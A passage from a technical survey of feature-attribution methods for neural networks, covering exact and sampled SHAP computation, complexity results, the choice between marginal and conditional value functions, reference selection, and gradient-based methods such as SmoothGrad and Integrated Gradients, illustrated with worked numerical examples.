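The integral runs from 0 to 1 and the product covers every feature except i. The integrand is a polynomial, so a weighted sum of its values at about d/2 points gives the integral exactly. On a survival model with 396,065 features, the exact calculation took about five minutes per explanation. Allowing an error of one millionth reduced the time to 0.36 seconds. Decision trees and several kinds of regression can be written as sums of such products, but a ReLU network can't in general be written as a sum of a manageable number of them.

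### What DeepSHAP approximates

DeepSHAP uses the network's layers to avoid running the network on coalitions. It computes Shapley values for each small component, such as one weighted sum or one ReLU, where they are easy to find. It divides each value by the change in the component's input to get a multiplier, then combines the multipliers backwards through the network as if they were slopes.

In the running example, the first unit's weighted sum goes from −1 at the reference to 2 at the input, while its output goes from 0 to 2. Its multiplier is therefore 2/3. The second unit's sum and output both go from 0 to 1, so its multiplier is 1. Including the output weights, the contributions that pass through each unit are:

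| | x1, exact | x1, DeepSHAP | x2, exact | x2, DeepSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First unit | 3 | 2.67 | 1 | 1.33 |
| Second unit | 1.5 | 2 | −0.5 | −1 |
| Total | 4.5 | 4.67 | 0.5 | 0.33 |

DeepSHAP's attributions add up to the correct total but divide it incorrectly among the features. The method treats each unit as a straight line between the reference and the input, so it doesn't account for the unit's output when only some features are present. For example, the first unit's output stays at zero when only x2 is present. The errors from the two units partly cancel here, but they may not in a larger network. Lundberg and Lee describe the underlying DeepLIFT rule as an approximation to SHAP values that assumes independent features and a linear network.

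### Sampling error

For other models, KernelSHAP samples some of the coalitions and solves the regression on the sample. This is more efficient than estimating each feature's contribution separately, because every evaluation of the model helps to estimate all the contributions. But the estimates vary between runs of KernelSHAP, and you can't tell by how much from a single run.

The widely used SHAP library reduces this error in two ways. Whenever it samples a coalition, it also samples the complement, which contains the features the coalition lacks. If the budget allows, it also includes every coalition of a given size instead of drawing them at random. Musco and Witter's method, LeverageSHAP, adds a third improvement by changing how often it draws coalitions of each size.

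KernelSHAP draws coalitions in proportion to their regression weights, a plausible rule of thumb. With 100 features, it draws coalitions of size 1 about 25 times as often as coalitions of size 50. Musco and Witter's method, LeverageSHAP, instead uses leverage scores, which measure how much a single observation can influence a regression's result. They prove that the scores have a simple form here, and that sampling by them amounts to drawing every size equally often. In their experiments, LeverageSHAP had about half the error of the library's optimised KernelSHAP on average.

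They also prove that, with high probability, LeverageSHAP's regression error is at most slightly larger than that of the true Shapley values. The number of model runs this requires grows only slightly faster than the number of features. If the features interact strongly, even the true values leave a large regression error, so the guarantee on each contribution is weaker. Other researchers later proved similar guarantees for KernelSHAP.

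Another approach is to learn a surrogate that is rich enough to represent interactions but simple enough that its Shapley values can be computed without sampling. *TN-SHAP-G* (Heidari and Rabusseau, 2026) does this for models whose inputs are graphs, such as molecules. With as few as 50 model runs, its contributions had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with the exact ones, where 1 means that the two lists are proportional. The computed values are exact only for the surrogate, so any mismatch between the surrogate and the model carries over to the attribution.

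### Which combinations are tractable

Whether exact computation is feasible depends on the model, the value function and the data distribution. A problem is tractable if some algorithm solves it in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. Most researchers believe that no such algorithm exists for NP-hard and co-NP-hard problems. A #P-hard problem is at least as hard as counting the solutions to any puzzle whose solutions are easy to check.

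Marzouk and colleagues compare three kinds of distribution: independent features, a finite dataset, and a hidden Markov model, which can represent some kinds of dependence between features. Their main results, together with the earlier ones they collect, are:

| Model | Absent features replaced from a reference or background distribution | Average conditional on the features present |
|---|---|---|
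| Linear regression, decision trees, tree ensembles for regression | Polynomial time for all three distributions | Polynomial time for independent features, NP-hard for a dataset, #P-hard for a hidden Markov model |
| Tree ensembles that classify by voting | NP-hard even with one reference input | NP-hard or #P-hard |
| Sigmoid networks | No polynomial-time algorithm with one reference input unless P = co-NP | NP-hard for independent features |
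| Recurrent ReLU networks | co-NP-hard even with one reference input | NP-hard for independent features |

The two kinds of tree ensemble differ because Shapley values are linear. A regression ensemble adds up the outputs of its trees, so its Shapley values are the sums of theirs. A voting ensemble also applies a threshold to the total, so the Shapley values of the separate trees no longer determine those of the ensemble. An ensemble's predicted class can therefore be hard to explain even when its raw score is easy to explain.

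Computing exact Shapley values is #P-hard for neural networks in general. The efficiency axiom helps explain why. Suppose that a classifier outputs 0 or 1 and that absent features take random values, with every input equally likely. The Shapley values then add up to f(x) minus the fraction of all inputs in class 1. Anyone who could compute the values quickly could also count the inputs in that class quickly, and a network can encode a logical formula whose solutions are hard to count.

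*SHAP Meets Tensor Networks* (Marzouk, Bassan and Katz, 2025) shows that width is the main obstacle to computing SHAP values exactly for binarised networks, whose weights and activations are all −1 or +1. The computation takes polynomial time if the width of the layers is bounded, but it remains hard for networks of constant depth.

Hardness results concern the worst case. They make it very unlikely that any algorithm is fast on every network, but a particular trained network may be much easier.

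### VeriSHAP: exact values by bounding coalitions

*Verified SHAP* (Boetius, Bassan and colleagues, 2026) presents VeriSHAP, an algorithm that takes advantage of easier cases. It uses techniques from neural network verification, where the aim is to prove that a network's output stays within certain limits for every input in some range. VeriSHAP groups coalitions into branches and bounds the marginal contributions within each branch, instead of evaluating coalitions one by one.

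Computing the Shapley value of feature i starts with a single branch that contains every coalition without i. Each switch can take any value between 0 and 1, which moves its feature between the reference value and the actual value. Bound propagation carries these ranges through the network layer by layer and gives lower and upper limits on the marginal contribution of i to any coalition in the branch.

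In the running example, where m is the switch for x2, the output is 2·ReLU(1 + m) + ReLU(2 − m) when x1 = 2 and zero when x1 = 0. The simplest form of bound propagation finds that each unit's output lies between 1 and 2, so the marginal contribution of x1 lies between 3 and 6. A better form carries linear expressions instead of plain ranges. Because both units are on, it simplifies the total to 4 + m, so the marginal contribution, and therefore the Shapley value of x1, must lie between 4 and 5.

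If the limits are too far apart, VeriSHAP splits the branch into the coalitions that include some other feature and those that don't. It bounds each new branch and adds the results, weighting each branch by the share of orders it represents. If a branch fixes the status of s features, with r of them present, its weight is 1/((s + 1)·C(s, r)). In the example, splitting on x2 leaves two branches with weight 1/2 each. The marginal contribution is exactly 4 in one and 5 in the other, so the weighted sum is 4.5.

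A branch needs no further splitting once its two limits are equal. This happens when all its inputs, with and without feature i, lie in the same linear region, because the marginal contribution is then wi(xi − x′i) for every coalition in the branch. A linear model has only one region, so the algorithm finishes at the starting branch. Boetius and colleagues write that the marginal contribution only needs to be linear over a branch, but the limits are equal only if it is constant. In the example it is 4 + m, which is linear but still requires a split, because the inputs with x1 = 0 lie in other regions.

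To save work, the full algorithm handles all the features together by bounding the output v(S) instead of each marginal contribution. At each step, it splits a batch of the branches that contribute most to the remaining uncertainty. This version loses the guarantee of finishing immediately on a linear model, because the output still varies within the starting branch.

Boetius and colleagues compared VeriSHAP with ExactSHAP, a routine in the SHAP library that runs every coalition. They explained ten inputs from each dataset using 100 background inputs, one GPU and a ten-minute limit. The table gives median times in seconds. The percentages are margins of error relative to the network's output, and a dash means the method ran out of time or memory.

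| Dataset | Features | ExactSHAP | VeriSHAP, within 10% | VeriSHAP, within 1% | VeriSHAP, exact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obesity | 16 | 4 | 18 | 18 | 18 |
| German | 20 | 9 | 16 | 19 | 20 |
| Mushroom | 22 | – | 17 | 20 | 25 |
| Default | 23 | – | 127 | 132 | 133 |
| Auto | 25 | – | 81 | 213 | 316 |
| Steel | 27 | – | 37 | 322 | – |
| Breast Cancer | 30 | – | 49 | 322 | – |
| Annealing | 38 | – | 269 | – | – |
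| Sonar | 60 | – | 13 | – | – |

These networks are small, with one to three hidden layers of 8 to 64 units. ExactSHAP ran out of memory, not time, on the larger problems. If its time doubled with each extra feature, a version that used less memory would take about 36 seconds on Mushroom and five minutes on Auto, close to VeriSHAP's times. VeriSHAP's advantage is clearer on the larger datasets, where evaluating every coalition is impractical. But a margin of 10% is wide for Sonar, since 60 features with equal shares of the output would get less than 2% each. On three other datasets, with 28, 56 and 58 features, VeriSHAP found no tight bounds.

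Boetius and colleagues tested a network that recognises handwritten digits. They divided an image of a 2 into 64 patches and explained the network's score for the digit 4, using zeros as the reference. There are more than 10^19 coalitions of patches, but VeriSHAP found the exact values in 34 seconds because the score was constant across very large groups of coalitions. The running time also depends on the type of network. On Mushroom, exact values took 25 seconds for a ReLU network and 670 seconds for one that used the smooth tanh function instead.

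Boetius and colleagues also used VeriSHAP to check sampling methods. On Mushroom, Default and Auto, KernelSHAP and a newer estimator, TreeMSR, both ran out of memory before matching VeriSHAP's accuracy. One run of either estimator is much faster than VeriSHAP but doesn't show how large its error is. Repeating KernelSHAP 100 times to measure the spread took 346, 123 and 351 seconds on the three datasets, while VeriSHAP took 25, 133 and 316. This comparison favours VeriSHAP, because far fewer repeats would give a rough idea of the spread. LeverageSHAP was closer to the exact values than KernelSHAP, and TreeMSR's accuracy varied widely between datasets.

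### Exact Shapley values are not exact weights

"Exact SHAP" means Shapley values computed without sampling or approximation error for a given value function. In the experiments on tabular data, the value function averages over 100 background inputs, and a different set of 100 would generally give different exact values.

An exact Shapley value is a contribution and an exact weight of the network is an effect, so the two generally differ. If every mixture of the input and the reference lies in the same linear region, each feature's Shapley value is its weight multiplied by its difference from the reference value. With the reference (1.5, 0.5), both differences are 0.5, so the weights 3 and 1 give Shapley values of 1.5 and 0.5. With the reference (0, 0), some mixtures fall in other regions, so the Shapley values also reflect how the network behaves there.

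## Deciding what replaces an absent feature

Shapley values depend on what replaces each absent feature. LIME's sampling raises the same issue, and *InstaSHAP* (2025) treats how features are removed as very important in both methods.

### Three value functions

Let xS be the explained input's values for the features in a coalition S, and let X be a random case from the data. There are three common choices:

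- Single reference: v(S) = f(xS, x′rest). Absent features take their values from one reference input x′.
- Marginal average: v(S) = E[f(xS, Xrest)]. Absent features take their values from a random case, and v(S) is the average output over all such cases.
- Conditional average: v(S) = E[f(X) | XS = xS]. The average covers only cases that match the explained input on the features in S.

Suppose a model uses a person's age and years of work experience, and the person is 22. When only age is present, the marginal average fills in experience from everyone in the data, including people who have worked for 30 years. The conditional average uses only other 22-year-olds. Many papers call the marginal version "interventional" and the conditional version "observational".

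A feature's marginal contribution is the average of its contributions relative to each reference case. Using the average case as a single reference can give a different result. For the example network at (2, 1), the reference (0, 0) gave contributions of 4.5 and 0.5, and (1.5, 0.5) gave 1.5 and 0.5. If each of these two cases makes up half the data, the marginal contributions are 3 and 0.5. With their midpoint, (0.75, 0.25), as the single reference, the contributions are 3.625 and 0.875. For a linear model, both calculations give wi(xi − E[Xi]).

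The marginal average removes the dependence between present and absent features but keeps the dependence among the absent ones. Some methods remove that too, by drawing each absent feature independently. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) shows that this changes the result. If f = x1·x2 and the features are either both 0 or both 1, with equal probability, the average output is 0.5. Drawing the features independently makes it 0.25, so the contributions add up to a different total.

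The marginal and conditional averages of f(xS, Xrest) differ only in the distribution they use for the absent features. If the features are independent, knowing xS doesn't change the distribution of the absent features, so the two averages are identical.

### Two features that are always equal

Suppose the model is f(x1, x2) = x1, X1 and X2 are always equal and have mean 0, and the input is (1, 1).

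| Features present | Marginal average | Conditional average |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 |
| x1 only | 1 | 1 |
| x2 only | 0 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |
| Contributions of x1 and x2 | 1 and 0 | 0.5 and 0.5 |

The two columns differ only when x2 is present alone. The marginal average then fills in x1 from the whole dataset, where its mean is 0. The conditional average uses only cases with X2 = 1, where X1 is always 1 too. The conditional choice therefore gives half the credit to x2, which the model ignores.

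The model f = x2 gives the same output as the previous model in every case that can occur. The conditional contributions are still 0.5 and 0.5, but the marginal ones change to 0 and 1. The model f = 101·x1 − 100·x2 also agrees with the other two in all real cases, but its marginal contributions are 101 and −100. These are also its exact weights, so reading the weights directly doesn't avoid the problem.

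The conditional choice moves less credit between features when the correlation is weaker. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) uses the model f = x1 + 2·x2 + 3·x3 at (1, 1, 1), with normally distributed features of mean 0 and variance 1. If only x2 and x3 are correlated, with correlation ρ, their conditional contributions are 2 + ρ/2 and 3 − ρ/2, while their marginal contributions remain 2 and 3.

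### The case for intervention

In *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) argue that the marginal average is the right choice in principle. They distinguish a feature of the world, such as a person's actual income, from the number typed into the model. Changing that number doesn't change the other inputs, however strongly the features are correlated in the world. The model's expected output after setting some inputs by hand is therefore the marginal average, and computing it requires no knowledge of causal relationships in the world.

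Janzing and colleagues think the marginal average is the correct one to use, whereas Lundberg and Lee's account of SHAP treats it only as an approximation of the conditional average. Janzing and colleagues also think attempts to "improve" this approximation are mistaken.

Their experiments add little to the argument. They used linear models, took wi(xi − E[Xi]) as the correct contribution, and found that marginal values came closer to it than conditional ones. But that expression is the formula for the marginal value, so marginal values were bound to come closer.

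Someone may want to know what would happen if a feature changed in the world, not only in the model's input. If X1 causes X2, changing X1 also changes X2. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) proposes a value function that includes such indirect effects, which marginal values leave out. For the model f = x2 in the example above, the contributions of X1 and X2 would be 0.5 each if X1 causes X2, instead of 0 and 1. If the two features are correlated only through a common cause, the causal values equal the marginal ones. Computing causal values requires at least some knowledge of the causal structure.

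### Inputs unlike any real case

Marginal replacement combines feature values from different cases, and the result may be impossible. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a dataset whose third feature is the product of the first two. If x1 and x2 are kept and x3 is drawn from another case, x3 will almost never equal their product. A single reference can cause the same problem, because a mixture of two real cases may be unrealistic.

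LIME's perturbations also combine feature values that never occur together in real data. For tabular data, LIME picks a bin for each feature independently. With four bins, two features that are always equal in real data get different bins in three-quarters of the samples.

Training does little to ensure sensible outputs on the unrealistic inputs that replacing features can create. In a ReLU network, these inputs may fall in linear regions that contain no training data, where the local weights are largely a by-product of fitting the network elsewhere. The attribution then depends partly on outputs that nobody would see in normal use. Kumar and colleagues note that people have exploited this weakness to build models whose bias doesn't show up in such explanations.

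### The case for staying close to the data

Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019), in *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*, start from the idea that v(S) should represent the model's output when we know only the features in S. The conditional average is the guess of that output with the smallest expected squared error. A guess that ignores correlations leaves out information that the known features give about the absent ones.

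They compared several methods using simulated data with ten skewed, correlated features. Kernel SHAP's average error was 1.182, compared with 0.199 for their best conditional estimator. However, they measured error against the exact conditional values, so their test has the same limitation as Janzing and colleagues' test. It shows that Kernel SHAP estimates conditional values poorly, but not that conditional values should be used.

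The choice can greatly change the explanation. Aas and colleagues explained a model that predicts mortgage default from 28 summaries of a customer's bank transactions, which they sorted into 12 groups of correlated features. For one customer, the group that raised the predicted risk most under their method lowered it most under Kernel SHAP.

Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020), in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, ran a test that didn't assume either formula was correct. They generated cases with 20 features. In a normal case, all the features are close to 0 or all are close to 1. In an outlier, the first five are close to one of these values and the rest are close to the other. They trained a model that detected the outliers perfectly, and counted an explanation as wrong unless it gave the first five features the five largest contributions.

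A quarter of the marginal explanations were wrong with the least noise, and two-thirds were wrong with the most. Conditional explanations were wrong far less often. The marginal calculation fails here because half of the normal cases lie near the opposite value, so mixing them with the explained input creates new outliers. This is good evidence that marginal values can mislead when a model is meant to detect broken correlations. But Frye and colleagues knew the exact data distribution in this test, and users almost never do.

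They also explain that when a model is very accurate, v(S) approaches the true probability of the outcome given the features in S, so a feature's conditional value measures the information that feature carries about the outcome. To check this, they trained a separate random forest on each of the 1,024 subsets of a set of ten features and divided up the accuracy gained by adding each feature. The results agreed with the conditional values of a single forest trained on all ten features.

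### Objections and replies

Sundararajan and Najmi object that conditional values give credit to features the model doesn't use. They trained a linear model on data from 442 diabetes patients. The model used only three of the ten features, but the other seven received nonzero conditional values. Someone checking whether a model uses a forbidden feature could wrongly conclude that it does.

Frye and colleagues would reply that a feature's information can influence the output even if the feature does not appear in the formula. Chen and colleagues trained a model to predict mortality without body mass index, and the conditional values still attributed part of the prediction to body mass index because it is correlated with features such as waist circumference. They suggest the same calculation could reveal that a model depends on a sensitive feature through its correlates, although they point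 out that an ordinary correlation analysis could too.

Sundararajan and Najmi also report that conditional contributions aren't linear, but their example shows instead that the contributions depend on which features the explanation includes. In the example, one model uses only y, another uses only x, and the contributions for the sum of the models differ from the sum of the contributions for each model. This happens because they explain each separate model using only the feature it contains. If both features are included throughout, the contributions do add up.

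Kumar and colleagues make that objection. For f = xA·xB at (1, 1), where the two features are independent with mean 0, each feature contributes 0.5. Adding a third feature, C, that always equals B raises the conditional contribution of A to 2/3 and gives B and C 1/6 each. The model's behaviour hasn't changed, but B and C together now get only a third of the credit. If the model ignores C, the marginal contributions of A, B and C are 0.5, 0.5 and 0.

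Sundararajan and Najmi raise another objection that applies to both averages. For f = x1 + x2 at (2, 2), the two features get unequal contributions if their means differ, although both enter the function in the same way. Janzing and colleagues reply that the contributions should differ, because the feature further from its mean does more to move the output away from the average output. Their reply seems right, because a contribution always depends on the reference as well as the model.

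Sundararajan and Najmi conclude that having so many versions makes the uniqueness of Shapley values meaningless for explanation. They also find that Lundberg and Lee's theorem omits a condition it needs, symmetry. Crediting each feature with what it adds when features are introduced in one fixed order also satisfies local accuracy, missingness and consistency, so those three properties alone don't determine Shapley values uniquely.

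Kumar and colleagues call the choice between the two averages a catch-22 because one needs an extra model of the data and the other needs outputs for unrealistic inputs. Chen and colleagues reply that each average suits a different purpose, and that people should decide whether they want to be "true to the model" or "true to the data".

Their example of the first purpose is a model of loan defaults. They ranked each applicant's features by contribution and replaced up to ten of the top ones with their average values. Following the marginal ranking reduced the predicted log odds of default much faster than following the conditional ranking. This was expected because the log odds were linear in the features, so a feature's marginal contribution is exactly the change from replacing it with its average.

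For the second purpose, they used measurements of 1,000 genes from leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of them. They fitted a lasso model, which tends to keep one feature from a correlated group and drop the others. Ranking genes by conditional values recovered more of the 40 than ranking by marginal values. But marginal values worked about as well with an elastic net, which spreads its weights over correlated features. Preparing the conditional calculation took six hours, while fitting the elastic net took seconds.

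Chen and colleagues think most uses of explainable AI call for explanations that are true to the model. That seems to me the right default for someone asking what a particular model does with its inputs, provided they check how unrealistic the mixtures are. Conditional values are better for asking which features carry information about the output.

Reporting correlated features as a group sometimes avoids the choice. In the example with two equal features, the contributions add up to 1 under both averages and for all three models. But in the mortgage example from Aas and colleagues, even group totals differ sharply between methods. They still recommend grouping, because it makes the contributions of dependent features easier to interpret. A group can rank among the most important even if none of its members does.

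### Estimating a conditional average

The marginal average is easy to estimate because any sample of past cases can supply the replacement values. The conditional average needs a different distribution for every coalition, and *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) notes that these distributions are typically unknown.

One approach is to average the outputs for past cases that match the input on the features in S. This works when there are only a few yes/no features but fails for continuous ones, where exact matches are rare. If no other case shares any of the input's values, the input matches only itself, and v(S) equals f(x) for every coalition except the empty one. All the features then get equal contributions, whatever the model does. Sundararajan and Najmi found that adding a tiny amount of noise to the diabetes data caused this.

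Accepting near matches helps, but requires deciding how close a match must be. Aas and colleagues weight past cases by their distance from the input on the features in S. If the weights fall off very slowly, all cases count nearly equally and the result approaches the marginal average, but if they fall off quickly, only a few cases count and the estimate is noisy. The method also gets worse as S grows, because close matches on many features are rare. Their best estimator in the ten-feature test used near matches for coalitions of up to three features and assumed a normal distribution for larger ones. The package described in *shapr* (2025) computes conditional values in R and Python.

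Frye and colleagues trained neural networks for the task instead. One approach learns to generate realistic values for the absent features, and the other learns to predict the model's output directly from the features present. They scored each by its squared error in predicting the model's output from partial inputs. The true conditional average would minimise this error. On handwritten digits, the error was 0.0448 for marginal replacement, 0.0257 for the generator and 0.0121 for direct prediction. Direct prediction also needed about a tenth as many runs of the model, but it requires training a new network for each model explained.

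These scores can rank estimators, but they usually can't show how far the best one is from the truth, because the lowest possible error is unknown. So even when a network's weights are known exactly, its conditional values still contain the errors of a second, estimated model.

### Choosing a reference for a question

A contribution helps explain why the model produced one output rather than another, and the reference determines that other output. Suppose a lender's score is an applicant's income in units of $10,000, minus 2 for each open loan, plus 0.1 for each year of age. The lender rejects a 25-year-old who earns $40,000 and has two open loans. The table shows the contributions relative to three references, each with an income of $60,000.

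| Reference | Income | Open loans | Age | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average applicant: two loans, aged 40 | −2 | 0 | −1.5 | −3.5 |
| Typical approved applicant: no loans, aged 45 | −2 | −4 | −2 | −8 |
| Approved applicant of the same age: no loans, aged 25 | −2 | −4 | 0 | −6 |

The open loans contribute nothing relative to the average applicant, who has just as many, but they are the largest part of the difference from a typical approved applicant. The second row is for the question "why this applicant rather than a typical approved one?" The third row leaves out age, which the applicant can't change. Sundararajan and Najmi suggest matching the reference to the applicant on such features when the explanation is meant to help someone act.

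A "typical" case should preferably be a real one, because averaging each feature over all approved applicants can produce an applicant with 0.4 mortgages, for whom the model's output may mean little. Alternatively, the lender can compute the contributions relative to each of many approved applicants and average them, which amounts to using the marginal average with only approved applicants as the data. The spread of the separate results shows how much the contributions depend on the choice of approved applicant. References that resemble the rejected applicant also tend to produce more realistic mixtures of the two.

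Conventional references need the same checks. Sarpong and Commey's list of common choices includes all zeros, the population average and a blurred copy of an image. With a single reference, any feature that equals its reference value gets a contribution of zero. If the reference is an all-black image, black pixels get a contribution of zero even if the model relies on a dark shape to recognise the object.

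Even with a well-chosen reference, a feature's contribution doesn't show how changing that feature would affect the output. Kumar and colleagues give the example of f(x) = 2 − (x − 1)², where x has mean 0 and variance 1. At x = 1 the output is 2 and the average output is 0, so the feature's contribution is +2. But the output is already at its maximum, so raising x further would lower it. With several features, a Shapley value also averages over many coalitions, and only one of its terms is the result of changing that feature alone in the applicant's actual case. To find out whether paying off a loan would help, an applicant needs the model's output with only that change made.

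## Attributing with gradients and paths

Shapley values compare a model's output when features are present with its output when they are absent. Gradient methods instead use a network's derivatives, which measure how fast the output changes as each feature changes. Derivatives take little computation, because one backward pass through the layers gives them for every feature at once. But a derivative describes the network only at a single point, and most of the methods in this section are designed to compensate for this.

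### The gradient and gradient times input

The gradient of f at x is the list of partial derivatives ∂f/∂xi. We compute it by working backwards from the output, multiplying by each weight on the way. A ReLU unit passes the product through unchanged if it is on and sets it to zero if it is off.

In the running example, f(x1, x2) = 2·ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1) + ReLU(x1 − x2), both units are on at (2, 1). The derivative for x1 is 2·1 + 1·1 = 3, and for x2 it is 2·1 + 1·(−1) = 1. The gradient (3, 1) contains the weights of the local affine map. These weights are effects, so they need no reference input and don't have to sum to a particular total.

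Gradient times input turns them into contributions:

φi = xi · ∂f/∂xi

At (2, 1), gradient × input gives contributions of (6, 1), which add up to 7, although the output is 5. The difference is the intercept of the local affine map, 3·x1 + x2 − 2. In any ReLU network, these contributions add up to the output minus the local intercept. The method implicitly uses (0, 0) as its reference, but it extends the current region's formula to that point instead of running the network there. The formula gives −2 at (0, 0), while the network gives 0.

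The contributions that gradient times input assigns can jump when the input changes only slightly. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) gives the example of a single unit, ReLU(x − 10). At x = 9.99, gradient times input assigns x a contribution of 0. At x = 10.01, it assigns x a contribution of 10.01, although the output is only 0.01.

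### Saturation

The opposite problem occurs when the output has stopped changing. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) uses the function 1 − ReLU(1 − x), which rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2, the gradient and gradient times input are both zero. Zero is the correct effect of a small change in x, but it is a poor measure of x's contribution relative to x = 0, because x is the only feature and the output has risen by 1.

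Removing features one at a time can fail in the same way. Shrikumar and colleagues describe a two-input network that behaves like 1 − ReLU(1 − x1 − x2). At (1, 1), setting either input to zero leaves the output at 1, so each input seems irrelevant. This is why DeepLIFT and Integrated Gradients, described below, compare the input with a reference.

It's less clear how often saturation matters in practice. Shrikumar and colleagues tested several methods by using them to choose up to 157 pixels to erase from images of handwritten digits, so that a network would classify each image as a different digit. Gradient times input chose pixels about as well as Integrated Gradients, which they took as a sign that neither saturation nor thresholds were common in this data. Thresholds did appear in a simulation with DNA sequences, where scores from gradient times input jumped once a sequence matched a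 known pattern closely enough, then barely changed as the match improved.

### Shattered gradients and SmoothGrad

Gradient maps of images tend to look noisy, with important pixels scattered almost at random. One reason is that the gradient can change completely between nearby inputs. Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues (2017), in *The Shattered Gradients Problem*, analysed this in ReLU networks with random, untrained weights. They assume that half the units in each layer are on for a typical input, and that a quarter are on for both of any two inputs. The gradient is a sum over all routes through units that are on, so each extra layer halves the fraction of one input's routes that it shares with the other.

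The correlation between the two gradients is then 1/2^L after L layers, which is less than one ten-millionth for 24 layers. In networks with skip connections, which let signals bypass layers, it can fall much more slowly, roughly as 1/√L. Balduzzi and colleagues expect training to reduce shattering, so these exact rates may not hold for trained networks.

Separate evidence suggests that gradients fluctuate in trained networks. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (Sotoudeh and Thakur, 2019) measured the gradient along straight lines from small photographs to slightly altered copies designed to fool the network. On average, the gradient differed from its starting value by more than 250%.

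Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, found large changes in a pixel's derivatives between two images that look identical to a person. They concluded that a local average would be more meaningful than the gradient at one point. SmoothGrad adds random noise to n copies of the input and averages their gradients:

φ = (1/n) Σ ∇f(x + noise)

If the noise in the running example has a standard deviation of 1 in each feature, the first unit is off in about 8% of copies and the second in about 24%. With many copies, SmoothGrad gives (2.60, 1.08) instead of (3, 1). These values are still effects, because they are the exact gradient of a blurred version of the network whose outputs are averaged over the noise. By Stein's lemma, they also equal the slopes of a linear surrogate fitted by ordinary least squares to many such copies. SmoothGrad is therefore close to a version of LIME that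 adds Gaussian noise to features instead of switching them on and off.

The noise level plays the same role as LIME's kernel width, and it has no obviously correct value. Smilkov and colleagues recommend noise of 10% to 20% of the range of pixel values, and saw little change beyond 50 copies. They judged this by eye, and they acknowledge that the scattered pixels in a raw gradient map might accurately show what the network does, so a cleaner map isn't necessarily more accurate. *AdaptGrad* (2024) reports that the noise pushes some samples outside the valid range of pixel values, which adds new noise to the map. SmoothGrad also doesn't fix saturation unless the noise is large enough to reach the sloping part of the function.

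### Integrated Gradients

Integrated Gradients averages the gradient along a straight line from a reference input x′ to the explained input x, then multiplies by the change in each feature:

φi = (xi − x′i) · ∫ ∂f/∂xi (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

The integral runs from α = 0, at the reference, to α = 1, at the input. In the running example with reference (0, 0), the points on the line are (2α, α). The first unit's sum is 3α − 1, so the unit turns on at α = 1/3. The second unit's sum is α, so that unit is on everywhere on the path after the start.

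| Part of the path | Share of the path | Gradient | Credit to x1 | Credit to x2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) to (2/3, 1/3) | 1/3 | (1, −1) | 2/3 | −1/3 |
| (2/3, 1/3) to (2, 1) | 2/3 | (3, 1) | 4 | 2/3 |
| Total | | | 14/3 | 1/3 |

The contributions add up to 5, which is f(x) − f(x′). This property, called completeness, is the same as efficiency for Shapley values. It holds for any path from x′ to x because each small step changes the output by the sum of the features' credits for that step. *Causal Integrated Gradients* (2026), for example, replaces the straight line with a path based on causal relationships between the features and keeps completeness.

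The Shapley values for the same input and reference are 4.5 and 0.5. Each averages a feature's contributions along two paths from the reference to the input, which change the features one at a time in opposite orders. On the path through (2, 0), x2 rises within the final region, where its slope is 1, so it contributes 1. On the path through (0, 1), x2 rises while both units are off, so it contributes nothing. Along the straight line, x2 contributes −1/3 while only the second unit is on and 2/3 once both are on, for a total of 1/3.

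Integrated Gradients also has a counterpart in game theory, the Aumann–Shapley method of sharing costs. Suppose we cut each feature's change into thousands of tiny pieces and add all the pieces in random order. At any moment, we will have added about the same fraction of every feature's change, so the input stays close to the straight line from the baseline. Shapley's rule instead adds each feature's whole change in one step.

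Integrated Gradients and Shapley's rule can disagree. For min(x1, x2) at (1, 3) with reference (0, 0), x1 is the smaller value all along the straight line from the reference to the input, so Integrated Gradients attributes the whole output to x1. Shapley's rule attributes half to each feature, because changing either one alone leaves the output at 0. Sundararajan and colleagues call a preference for either answer somewhat subjective.

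The straight line from the reference to the input has practical advantages. It needs only tens or hundreds of gradients, even with thousands of pixels, and it avoids combining some features of the input with others from the reference. For images, a darkened photograph is probably more realistic than a patchwork of photograph and black squares. This advantage is weaker for tables. If a feature is always 0 or 1 in the data, nearly every point on the line has a value that never occurred in the training data.

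They argue that the straight line is the only single path that always treats interchangeable features alike, though they note that averages over several paths, such as Shapley's, can do so too. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, report that other researchers have found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims, and they prove four corrected versions. One requires linearity, completeness, zero credit for irrelevant features and a condition called symmetric monotonicity.

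The method assumes that the network has a gradient almost everywhere along the path. This holds when the path crosses a crease, but can fail when it follows one. In the running example, the line from (0, 0) to (1, 1) lies on the second unit's crease. The attributions are (2, 0) if that unit is counted as on and (1, 1) if it is counted as off. Replacing each ReLU with a smooth curve such as softplus gives attributions that approach (1.5, 0.5) as the curve gets closer to a ReLU.

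### Finding every boundary with ExactLine

Most software approximates the integral by adding up gradients at evenly spaced points. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually approximate the integral to within 5%, and they recommend checking that the contributions add up to roughly f(x) − f(x′). They used 100 to 1,000 steps for a translation model.

This check can miss large errors in individual features. In the running example, ten steps at α = 0.1, 0.2, …, 1 give contributions of 4.8 and 0.4. The total is 5.2, only 4% too high, but the contribution of x2 is 20% too high. In a network with many creases, errors from different creases can also cancel in the total but remain in individual features. *A Polynomial Architecture-Attribution Co-Design Framework for Exact Aumann-Shapley Attribution in GNNs* (2026) proves that, for smooth models, the gap in the total equals the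 numerical error of the summed integral, but this result doesn't cover the errors in individual features.

Sotoudeh and Thakur's algorithm, ExactLine, removes the approximation for piecewise-linear networks. It finds every point where the line crosses from one region into another:

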